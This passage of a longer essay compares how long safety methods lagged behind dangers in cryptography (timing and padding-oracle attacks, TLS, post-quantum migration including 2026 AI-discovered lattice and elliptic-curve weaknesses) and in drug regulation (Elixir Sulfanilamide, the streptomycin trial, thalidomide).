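In 1996 Paul Kocher published an attack that recovers a secret key by timing the computer that uses it. To decrypt a message with RSA, the most common public-key system, a computer raises the message to a secret power. A simple program works through the bits of that power one at a time, squaring the current result at every bit and doing an extra multiplication only if the bit is 1.

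That multiplication is slower for some messages than for others. An attacker who has timed many decryptions can calculate which messages would have needed a slow multiplication at a given bit. If those decryptions took longer on average, the bit is 1. The attacker then moves on to the next bit, and eventually has the whole key.

Attacks like this, which use timing, power consumption or other physical traces, are called *side-channel attacks*. A proof by reduction normally treats decryption as a mathematical function with no running time, and so does Lowe's model. Kocher also described a defence called blinding, in which the computer multiplies each message by a random number before decrypting it and removes the effect afterwards, so that the attacker doesn't know what numbers the computer is working on. Blinding had been public for seven years when the widely used library OpenSSL turned it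 on by default in 2003, after David Brumley and Dan Boneh had used timing to extract a key from a server across a local network.

### Bleichenbacher's attack and its return

Web browsers use a protocol called SSL, later renamed TLS, to connect securely to websites. In early versions, the browser could choose a secret, pad it into a fixed format that begins with the bytes 0 and 2, encrypt it with the server's RSA key and send it. Servers that decrypted a message and found the wrong format sent back a distinctive error.

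In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that this error message was enough to reveal the secret. An attacker can alter an RSA-encrypted number so that the number inside is multiplied by any number he chooses, a property like the one that made 17 and 4 useful above. He records one encrypted secret, sends the server many altered versions and watches for errors. Each time the server returns no error, he knows the multiplied secret begins with 0 and 2, which limits what the original can be. After about a million attempts, only one possibility is left.

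Theorists had already studied attackers who can get other messages decrypted, but many practitioners had thought such attackers unrealistic. Bleichenbacher's attack needed much less, only a server response that showed whether a decrypted message had the right format.

TLS 1.0, published in 1999, instructed servers to hide the error by continuing with a random secret. A more secure padding format was available, but according to van der Merwe's *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018), later versions kept the old one to stay compatible with existing software. Programmers therefore had to make servers respond to bad messages exactly as they did to good ones, including in timing, and they repeatedly failed. In December 2017, 19 years after the original attack, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that more than a quarter of the hundred most popular websites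 were vulnerable to slight variations of it. They demonstrated the attack by signing a message with Facebook's private key.

### Koblitz and Menezes on security proofs

Starting in 2004, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in a series of papers that cryptographers were overstating what their proofs showed. They preferred to call the proofs "reductions", because "proof of security" suggests to most people that a system can't fail.

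They pointed out that published proofs contain mistakes. The more secure padding format, OAEP, came with a proof in 1994, and Victor Shoup published a paper showing a gap in it seven years later. Other researchers soon repaired the proof for RSA. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk dropped a check from an existing protocol because a proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes found a flaw in the proof and attacks that the check would have stopped.

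A correct proof may also guarantee very little. The reduction above runs the attacker's program about 20,000 times. If the program takes an hour, the reduction solves the hard problem in 20,000 hours, which is a contradiction only if the problem is known to take longer than that. In many reductions the gap is far larger. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that, for one well-known random number generator at a recommended size, the theorem guaranteed security only against attackers who computed for less than one step.

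Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 that misreading a proof was no reason to give up rigorous analysis. Other defenders argued that a proof is useful mainly because its author has to state the goal, the attacker's powers and the assumptions, so others can see what is missing. Ivan Damgård thought in 2007 that theorists and practitioners both needed to think harder about what the theorems mean in practice.

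The history of padding supports the defenders on the main point. OAEP's original proof was faulty, and in 2001 James Manger found that OAEP could leak information through error messages too. But the standard soon included precautions against his attack, and the repaired proof remains accepted. The older format never had a proof against this kind of attacker and was still causing security problems in 2017. Koblitz and Menezes were right, though, that a theorem with a very loose reduction shouldn't reassure anyone about a particular key size.

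### Patching TLS after each attack

The first version of SSL was "broken at birth", as Paterson, in *TLS*, put it in a lecture. Netscape, which made an early web browser, released the protocol in 1995, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, then took it over. TLS 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 followed in 1999, 2006 and 2008. Van der Merwe calls the process of those years "design-release-break-patch". Researchers had warned about many of the weaknesses long before anyone turned them into working attacks:

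| Weakness | Warning | Working attack | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can predict a value used to start encrypting the next message | 1995 | BEAST, 2011 | 16 |
| Attacker can confuse negotiations over different ciphers | 1996 | Logjam, 2015 | 19 |
| Compression gives away information about the text | 2002 | CRIME, 2012 | 10 |
| Server takes slightly longer to reject some faulty messages | 2006 | Lucky 13, 2013 | 7 |

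The 2006 warning was in the TLS 1.1 specification. Its designers knew that their fix left a small timing difference, but didn't think anyone could exploit it. OpenSSL needed about 500 new lines of code to remove that difference. TLS 1.2 allowed signatures based on the hash function MD5 four years after researchers had produced MD5 collisions.

Van der Merwe observes that the people who ran TLS seemed to need a working attack before they would replace a weak design. In 2013 researchers published an attack on RC4, a TLS cipher with known flaws, but it needed about 17 billion encryptions of the same secret and about 2,000 hours. In early 2015 three quarters of surveyed websites still accepted RC4. Van der Merwe and two colleagues reduced the number of encryptions needed to between 67 million and 270 million for passwords, aiming to make RC4 "indefensible". The IETF banned it from TLS in March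 2015.

Cryptographers had also published several proofs about TLS by then. One covered only key exchange without authentication, another covered a shortened version of the protocol, and others covered particular ways of agreeing on a key. None fully considered how the different kinds of opening exchange, or *handshake*, might interact. In 2014 the Triple Handshake attack combined three handshakes to impersonate a user, reviving an attack that the IETF thought it had patched in 2010. The team that found Triple Handshake had been writing an implementation of TLS alongside proofs about its code.

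### Analysing TLS 1.3 before release

The IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014 and invited researchers to attack the drafts. The new version removed compression, RC4 and the method of sending secrets that Bleichenbacher had attacked. The IETF also changed the design to make it easier to analyse. Earlier versions had used the same keys for the end of the handshake and for the data that followed, which complicated every proof, so TLS 1.3 uses separate keys. Several teams analysed successive drafts, some with proofs by reduction and others with automated tools. In February 2016 many of them met the people writing the standard at a workshop to discuss whether it was ready.

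Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, used a tool called Tamarin, which can reason about any number of conversations at once. Like Lowe's intruder, Tamarin's attacker controls the network but can't break the encryption. The tool couldn't find the whole proof by itself, so the researchers supplied many intermediate steps. They showed that draft 10 met its main goals. They then added a proposed feature that would let a server ask the user to prove who they are after the handshake, and found an attack:

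1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each pair keeps a shared key for resuming the conversation later.
2. Alice resumes her conversation with Charlie while Charlie resumes his with Bob. Charlie copies the nonces from each to the other, so that the two handshakes look the same apart from their final check values.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires proof of identity. Bob asks for a signature, and Charlie passes the request to Alice.
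4. Alice signs a fingerprint of her handshake, which leaves out the final check values. It matches the fingerprint of Charlie's handshake with Bob, so Bob accepts her signature and takes Charlie for Alice.

Charlie again used Alice's willingness to talk to him to deceive Bob, and the fix is again to have her say more about which conversation she is in. In draft 11 her signature also covers the final check values, which depend on the shared keys and so differ between the two conversations. Somebody had already suggested this change, but the working group hadn't known that security depended on it. The researchers reported the attack in October 2015, almost three years before the IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. Around the time of that report, another team proved draft 10 secure without finding the problem, probably because the feature wasn't officially in the draft yet.

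Van der Merwe gives three reasons for the change in approach. Tools had improved enough to handle a protocol as complicated as TLS, the working group asked for analysis while it could still change the design, and the attacks since 2009 had drawn researchers to the subject. Researchers could now also publish in leading venues by showing that a draft was secure, whereas previously the surest way to get attention had been to break a finished standard.

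The lengths of the lags depend on when the method is dated, and the right date depends on whether tools or the willingness to act were missing. Wide use of secure web connections began around 1995. If the method dates from Lowe's 1996 paper, the method lag was 1 year and the adoption lag, up to the release of TLS 1.3, was 22. But Lowe's protocol had only three messages and one kind of handshake. If the method dates from 2016, when Tamarin covered the main combinations of handshakes in a TLS draft, the lags were 21 years and 2. The later date fits Triple Handshake, which depended on interactions that earlier analyses had left out. The earlier date better fits the weaknesses in the table, which people had spotted without any such tool and which remained mainly because nobody had acted.

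Analysis before release missed at least one attack on TLS 1.3. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that if two computers share a key in advance and each can act as both client and server, an attacker can trick one of them into a TLS 1.3 conversation with itself. The proofs had assumed that a computer would use such a key in only one role. A proof about the protocol also doesn't cover the programs that implement it. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, an implementation with verified code, but few people use it, partly because applications written for OpenSSL would need rewriting, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*.

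The TLS working group now has a standing panel of experts who advise on whether a proposed change needs new analysis. The group's page *tls fatt* explains that their advice can range from "nothing required" to a full model in a particular tool. A participant's proposal for reforming the process, IETF's *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026), calls it "a historic change" but warns that few people can do the analysis and that the tools are hard to learn.

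## Preparing for quantum computers before they exist

TLS 1.3 went through four years of analysis before its release in 2018, but everyone involved knew that a large enough quantum computer would defeat both its key exchange and its signatures. At the time, there was no standard replacement for either. Nobody had built such a computer then, and nobody has announced one since. Cryptographers have been preparing for one since the 1990s, so in this case the work on assurance began well ahead of the dangerous capability.

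### What Shor's algorithm would break

Public-key cryptography relies on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. RSA is secure only if nobody can recover two large primes from their product. Most websites now use elliptic curves to agree on keys. This method relies on another problem, the *discrete logarithm*, in which an attacker has to work out, roughly, how many times someone repeated a known operation to get from one public value to another.

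In November 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at AT&T, presented a fast way to solve both problems on a quantum computer. Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, showed that the number of steps grows only as a polynomial in the number of digits, so longer keys give little protection. The method for factoring looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example:

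1. Pick a number, say 2, and divide its successive powers by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 6.
2. Take the power halfway through, 2³ = 8. Its square leaves a remainder of 1, so 8² − 1 = (8 − 1) × (8 + 1) = 63 is a multiple of 21.
3. Find the largest number that divides both 7 and 21, which is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21, which is 3. These are the two primes.

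If a starting number doesn't work, one picks another. An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the length of the pattern, which would take far too long when the number being factored has 600 digits. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the powers at once, then apply an operation that cancels out the results that don't fit the pattern.

Shor's algorithm doesn't work on ciphers such as AES or on hash functions. The best general quantum attack on those is a faster search, and doubling the key length offsets the speedup.

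The warning was unusually precise about which systems would fail and what an attacker would have to build, so people could estimate how far away the danger was. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a common size of RSA key would take eight hours on a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week, without assuming better hardware.

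### The search for replacements

One replacement, a public-key system using error-correcting codes, predates the quantum threat. Robert McEliece proposed it in 1978, and neither ordinary nor quantum attacks have broken it at suitable sizes. But its public keys run to hundreds of kilobytes, so hardly anyone used it. In the 2000s researchers developed more practical systems based on lattices, sets of quadratic equations and eventually maps between elliptic curves.

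On 20 December 2016 NIST asked the world's cryptographers for replacements, setting a deadline of 30 November 2017, as C4ISRNET (2016) reported. It followed the model of the AES competition and accepted 69 candidates into the first round. In July 2022 it chose four winners, and in August 2024 it published the first three standards:

- ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a key;
- ML-DSA, for digital signatures;
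- SLH-DSA, also for signatures, which depends only on hash functions but produces much longer signatures.

### How researchers broke Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three finalists for signatures when Beullens broke it in early 2022. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations, and the key's owner knows a hidden family of solutions. The attack, described in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, searches for one of these solutions by guessing. Each guess produces 64 much simpler equations, and about one time in 15, one of the hidden solutions also satisfies them. The extra equations cut the unknowns from 96 to 31, so a laptop can find the solution or rule out the guess in about three and a half hours. A full attack takes 53 hours on average.

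This attack was on the smallest version in the second round of the competition. Rainbow's designers had since enlarged that version slightly, and Beullens estimated that breaking the enlarged one would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. The attack also weakened the versions for higher security levels, but they remained impractical to break.

SIKE failed more completely. NIST advanced it to a fourth round on 5 July 2022, according to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), a presentation by the two researchers who broke it. They published their attack before the end of the month. In SIKE, two users each take a secret route from one elliptic curve to another and publish where they end up. They also publish where their route sends two particular points, so that each can combine the other's route with their own. Sutherland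 (2022) notes in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that these extra points had always been a worry.

Castryck and Decru used the points to test guesses about Bob's route a step or two at a time. A correct guess makes a certain surface split into two elliptic curves, and a wrong guess almost never does. This follows from a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. An attacker can therefore work out the route in stages instead of guessing all of it at once.

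Doge Protocol (2022) passed on the attack's running times in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a discussion on NIST's mailing list. Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* identified the processor.

| Scheme and version | Time to recover the key | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, smallest second-round version | 53 hours on average | standard laptop |
| SIKE, level 1 | 62 minutes | one core of an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2 |
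| SIKE, level 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes | same |
| SIKE, level 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes | same |
| SIKE, level 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes | same |

David Jao, who co-invented the underlying method in 2011, confirmed the result on the mailing list and mentioned a change that might block the attack. Within two weeks, another participant reported a two-page paper that claimed to break the changed version too.

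Neither attack needed a quantum computer. Anyone who had replaced elliptic curves with SIKE to guard against future quantum computers would have lost protection against attackers with ordinary ones. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they used a *hybrid*, which combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve exchange so that an attacker would have had to break both.

Researchers broke both schemes during NIST's competition, before anyone had to use them, but only 17 years after Rainbow was introduced and 11 years after the method behind SIKE was. Those years were weaker evidence of security than they seemed. Beullens reports that attacks on Rainbow tailed off after 2008 and picked up again only when the scheme entered the competition. The theorem used to break SIKE was older than SIKE, but few people attacking ciphers knew the part of number theory it came from.

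### Mosca's inequality

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". Waiting until someone builds a quantum computer is therefore too late for any message that must still be secret by then. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, put the condition as an inequality. Let

- *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret;
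- *Y* be the number of years it will take to replace the old encryption;
- *Z* be the number of years until an attacker has the machine.

If *X* + *Y* > *Z*, some secrets will come out too early. The last message to use the old encryption is sent in year *Y* and must stay secret until year *X* + *Y*, but the attacker can read it from year *Z*.

We assume, for illustration, that the machine arrives in 2040, so *Z* is 14 counting from 2026. The table shows how many years too early an attacker could read the last messages sent under the old encryption if the migration finishes in 2035 (*Y* = 9) or in 2030 (*Y* = 4).

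| Data | *X* | Exposure if finished in 2035 | Exposure if finished in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | 1 | none | none |
| Trade secret | 10 | 10 + 9 − 14 = 5 years | none |
| Medical record | 50 | 50 + 9 − 14 = 45 years | 50 + 4 − 14 = 40 years |

For trade secrets, the five years between the two finishing dates determine whether the data stays protected. For medical records, *X* alone is larger than *Z*, so even an overnight migration would protect only the records sent afterwards, not the copies that attackers already have.

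Signatures are less urgent, because nobody can forge one with a quantum computer until such a computer exists. So *X* is close to zero, except for keys built permanently into equipment, such as those that satellites or cars use to check software updates.

### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on a problem called *learning with errors*. A computer can solve 256 exact equations in 256 unknowns using school algebra. Adding a small random error to each equation makes this method fail, because combining the equations magnifies the errors. Solving equations with these errors amounts to finding a nearby point in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

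A table of coefficients for 256 equations in 256 unknowns has 65,536 entries. The designers saved space by generating each row from the one before, so 256 entries are enough. This makes the lattice *structured*, and cryptographers had long wondered whether an attacker could exploit the pattern.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that its unreleased Claude models had found, including a quantum algorithm that does exploit it. The algorithm's running time is *quasi-polynomial*, roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured block. Cryptographers had assumed an exponential running time, for which doubling *n* squares the attacker's work. If the running time were exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the work from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas squaring it would give 2¹²⁸.

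The real algorithm needs far more operations than that simple formula suggests. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who received the results two weeks before publication, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far out of reach. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks, while the new algorithm's advantage appears only as the blocks themselves grow. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, since a mistake made in a hurry would be more dangerous than the attack.

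Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other results in the collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Anthropic counted all this as meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. It still expects someone to improve the quantum attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will ever make it work against the real standards.

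It advised continuing the migration, because a far smaller quantum computer than this attack needs would be enough to break the older systems. It also called for hybrids, the highest security level each application can support, and software that lets engineers quickly replace one algorithm with another. It recommended that NIST standardise other kinds of schemes, even if they are less efficient. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

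In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on another lattice scheme, HAWK, a candidate in NIST's later competition for signatures. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remain impractical to break, and the method doesn't apply to ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The model took about 60 hours to find and verify the attack. Researchers took 17 years to find the fatal attack on Rainbow, though many of them weren't working on it full-time.

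### Weaknesses in the systems still in use

NIST had another reason for urgency. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these did not pose an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

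Nobody has officially named the systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, worked from a list of algorithms that the NSA had told operators to look for. The list includes the 256-bit elliptic curves that most websites use, but not RSA or some larger curves, so Valsorda inferred that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be a serious threat only alongside big progress in building quantum computers, and the agencies mentioned no such progress. Both inferences are reasonable, but they rest on the wording of official announcements.

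If Valsorda is right, *Z* for those curves now depends on how soon somebody else finds the same mathematics and how much computing the attack takes, not on whether anyone builds a quantum computer. Planners had been watching quantum hardware, where progress was fairly visible, and had much less warning of this attack. It is partly luck that the replacements designed to resist quantum computers were ready.

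### Deadlines and progress

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report from October 2026, sets the current timetable. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, meaning that people may still use them at their own risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It will forbid them under its standards after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must switch to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures in 2031 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026; Pogorelec, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). The NSA's own rules for military and intelligence systems include a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

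This timetable lasted about five weeks. In its December statement, NIST promised a faster one soon (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their systems by mid-2027, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Post-quantum key agreement is much more widely adopted than post-quantum signatures. Ryan reports that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH, a common tool for logging in to servers. Most of them combine it with an elliptic curve. Few protocols use the new signatures yet. This order made sense as long as the only threat was a future quantum computer, because only recorded messages were already at risk.

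Signatures are also harder to replace than key exchange. Two computers can use post-quantum key exchange as soon as both support it. But a website with a post-quantum certificate is no safer while browsers still accept the old kind, because an attacker with a quantum computer can forge an old one. As Valsorda points out, users are safe only once their software trusts no vulnerable keys. If an attack on elliptic curves became practical next year, the weak spot would be software that still trusted those keys.

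### What made the lead possible, and what could waste it

The lag depends on which technology counts as the capability. If it is a quantum computer that arrives in 2040, the method lag is −16 years, because the standards were published in 2024. The first working machine is the right one to date because a single hostile owner is enough to cause harm. If the capability is public-key cryptography on the web, in wide use since about 1995, users waited 29 years for a standard defence against a weakness that Shor had already described. The negative figure is better for judging danger because nobody could carry out the attack during those 29 years, but it leaves out the messages that attackers recorded to decrypt later.

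Shor's warning was necessary for this lead, but it can't have been enough, because Dobbertin gave a clear warning about the hash function MD5 in 1996 and attackers still used MD5 to spread malware sixteen years later. The main difference was the hardware. Attackers could break MD5 with computers anyone could buy, whereas nobody has built a quantum computer of the necessary size despite decades of effort.

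NIST didn't call for quantum-resistant algorithms until 22 years after Shor's paper. If someone had built a quantum computer capable of running Shor's algorithm at scale in 2010, there would have been no standards to switch to, and probably no choice but McEliece, with its huge keys. The delay was partly useful, since researchers invented most of the practical candidates in that time. But cryptography's lead over quantum computers is due at least as much to the difficulty of building them as to foresight.

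NIST turned scattered academic work into standards people could adopt. Its competition encouraged cryptographers to attack schemes they had stopped studying, and suppliers had a reason to build the winning schemes into their products because NIST had authority over federal systems.

Slow migration could still use up the lead. Pogorelec reports that, according to NIST, past changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years. At that pace, a migration that started in 2024 would finish between 2034 and 2044. Rushing is also risky. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, fears something like the Y2K repairs but without the years of planning and testing, and thinks that secrecy about the December findings makes panic more likely. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had already rattled markets.

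Secrecy is hard to avoid while most websites still depend on the weak systems, because publishing the attack method would help attackers. But secrecy also keeps designers from testing new schemes against the method, as happened with differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s and 1980s. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants AI companies to share even their failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into attacking each. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has instead halted the companies' research on cryptography and wants to see any findings first if the research resumes.

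A practical attack on structured lattices would break both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. SLH-DSA would remain for signatures, and in 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for key agreement. Browser and server developers have spent years adding ML-KEM and would have to start again with HQC. If the backups failed as well, Doge Protocol guessed in 2022 that finding and testing new schemes might take a decade.

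## Testing drugs before they are sold

Cryptographers can attack a new cipher for years without hurting anyone, but drug companies eventually have to give a new medicine to people to learn what it does to them. They therefore test it first on animals, then on a few people, then on more. Most of these tests are older than the laws that require them, and in the United States both of the main laws passed only after a disaster.

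### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide treated streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and shipments began in September. The mixture killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

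The company had made 240 gallons. Almost all the field staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) searched for it, and with help from state and local officials they recovered all but about six gallons, which patients had already drunk. It was legal to sell a poisonous drug without testing it, so the FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol, which the mixture didn't contain. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it.

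A few simple experiments on animals would have revealed the danger, but Massengill was not required to run any. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. Animal tests of this kind were also already available. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) reports that Alexander Fleming had injected penicillin into rabbits and mice to see whether it harmed them before he announced the drug in 1929.

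The deaths revived a drug reform bill that had stalled in Congress. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, sales could normally begin. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

### The streptomycin trial

It is often harder to tell whether a drug works than whether it is poisonous, because many patients get better anyway. When tuberculosis reached the lining of the brain, almost every patient died, so a few survivors were enough to show that the antibiotic streptomycin helped. But patients often recovered from tuberculosis of the lungs, even when it was advanced, so doctors could easily credit a useless drug with those recoveries.

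In 1946 the British government bought 50 kilograms of streptomycin from the United States, far too little for everyone who might need it. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that it would be unethical to use it on lung patients without finding out how much it added to bed rest, the standard treatment. Crofton (2004), in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, describes the trial that Britain's Medical Research Council then ran, in which he had worked as a young doctor:

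1. Hospital doctors put forward patients aged 15 to 30 with recent, worsening disease in both lungs. The trial's central office decided who was eligible.
2. Once a patient was accepted, staff opened the next in a numbered series of sealed envelopes. The card inside was marked "S" for streptomycin or "C" for control, in an order set by random numbers.
3. Both groups stayed in bed, and one also received streptomycin, for four months.
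4. Three specialists graded each month's X-rays without knowing which patients had received the drug.

None of the patients knew they were in a trial. The results came out in October 1948:

| | Streptomycin and bed rest (55 patients) | Bed rest alone (52 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Died within six months | 4 (7%) | 14 (27%) |
| Died within a year | 12 (22%) | 24 (46%) |
| Improved on X-ray at six months | 51% | 8% |

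Crofton gives 15 early deaths in the control group, but the statistics in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (Armitage, 2009) are consistent with 14.

Random allocation makes these numbers easy to interpret. If streptomycin had not affected anyone's survival, the same 18 patients would have died within six months whichever group they were in, and random allocation would have put about nine of them in each. A result as favourable to streptomycin as 4 deaths against 14 would then have occurred by chance less than once in a hundred trials. This calculation doesn't require knowing which patients were stronger or better nourished, because the allocation didn't depend on those differences.

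Earlier researchers had usually given the treatment to every second patient, so a doctor who knew what the next patient would get could decide whom to enrol. In a British trial of a pneumonia serum in the early 1930s, doctors apparently put older patients in the untreated group to avoid wasting serum on them, according to *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials*. Random numbers alone wouldn't have prevented this if the doctors could have seen the list. *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015) reports the historian David Greenwood's view that the sealed envelopes were the real novelty, since others had used random allocation before.

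The trial also showed that some patients improved impressively on bed rest alone, and that many of those on streptomycin improved for a few months, then got worse as their bacteria became resistant. Doctors treating patients one at a time might have misread both results. The Medical Research Council's next trial added a second drug, PAS. Resistance appeared in at most 9 per cent of patients on both drugs, compared with 70 per cent of those on streptomycin alone (Kerantzas and Jacobs).

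Other researchers were slow to copy the method. In trials on pregnancy and newborn babies, alternation and similar schemes remained the main way of allocating patients until the early 1960s, and were still used in nearly a quarter of them in the late 1970s.

### Thalidomide

In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative. Its researchers had been unable to kill mice even with enormous doses, and the company advertised the drug as completely harmless. *The History of Thalidomide* points out that the researchers never measured how much of the drug reached the animals' blood. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, so the mice had probably absorbed very little. George Somers, chief pharmacologist of the British distributor, later found that a finely ground version in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice.

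Doctors also gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and that more than 10,000 children were born with severe damage, most visibly missing or shortened limbs. The first child known to be affected was born in December 1956, before the sedative went on sale, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought samples home. Nobody connected the drug to the damage until 1961, when William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany did so independently. The drug came off the German and British markets that November.

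Grünenthal had not given thalidomide to pregnant animals, although the idea of such a test already existed. In a 1954 study of another sedative, meprobamate, researchers had mated rats that were taking the drug and examined their young. Researchers had been studying birth defects in animals since the 1930s, when sows deprived of vitamin A gave birth to piglets without eyes (*Teratogens*).

Sources disagree about whether such a test would have caught thalidomide. Somers gave the drug to pregnant rabbits after its withdrawal and by April 1962 had published evidence of limb defects like those in children. But *Are animal models predictive for humans?* cites a review by the toxicologist James Schardein, who found that tests on some ten strains of rats, fifteen strains of mice and eleven breeds of rabbits had produced defects only occasionally. *The History of Thalidomide*, which defends animal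 research, blames many of the negative results on poor technique. Rats and mice eat deformed young, small skeletal defects are hard to see without staining, and thalidomide quickly breaks down in some solutions. In rats, the drug also tended to kill embryos outright, which would show up as smaller litters.

A rat study like the one for meprobamate could therefore have missed the limb defects, though smaller litters might have given a warning. A careful study in rabbits would probably have caught the defects. Rabbits were ordinary laboratory animals in 1957, but the importance of testing more than one species became clear only because of thalidomide. Companies must now test new drugs for effects on development in at least two species (Society of Toxicology's *The Tragedy of Birth Defects*).

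The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because of the 1938 Act. When the Merrell Company applied to sell the drug there, Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge of the application, kept asking for better safety data. She was suspicious because of reports of nerve damage in long-term users, and she also worried about the drug's effects in pregnancy. She had still not approved it when the birth defects became known. But the law put few limits on experimental use, and Merrell had already given American doctors about 2.5 million tablets. At least 17 children in the United States were born with defects.

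### The 1962 amendments

In October 1962 the US Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe (Global Health NOW). Companies also had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, whereas previously they only had to wait for the FDA's review deadline to pass.

A requirement to prove efficacy would not have stopped thalidomide, which was a very effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high prices and exaggerated claims in the drug industry since 1959, but his bill had stalled, much as the earlier bill had before 1938. Public anger over thalidomide got it passed. The resulting amendments tightened control of experimental drugs, but the tests for birth defects that might have prevented the disaster came separately, in FDA guidelines of 1966.

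The law called for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which in practice made controlled trials a condition of selling a new drug. The lags differ according to the kind of failure:

| Failure | Wide use | Method exists | US requirement | Method lag (years) | Adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug is poisonous | 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide | 1929, Fleming's animal tests | 1938 | −8 | 9 |
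| Drug causes birth defects | 1957, thalidomide | 1954, meprobamate study in rats | 1966 | −3 | 12 |
| Same | 1957 | 1962, thalidomide study in rabbits | 1966 | 5 | 4 |
| Drug doesn't work | 1937, sulfa drugs | 1948, streptomycin trial | 1962 | 11 | 14 |

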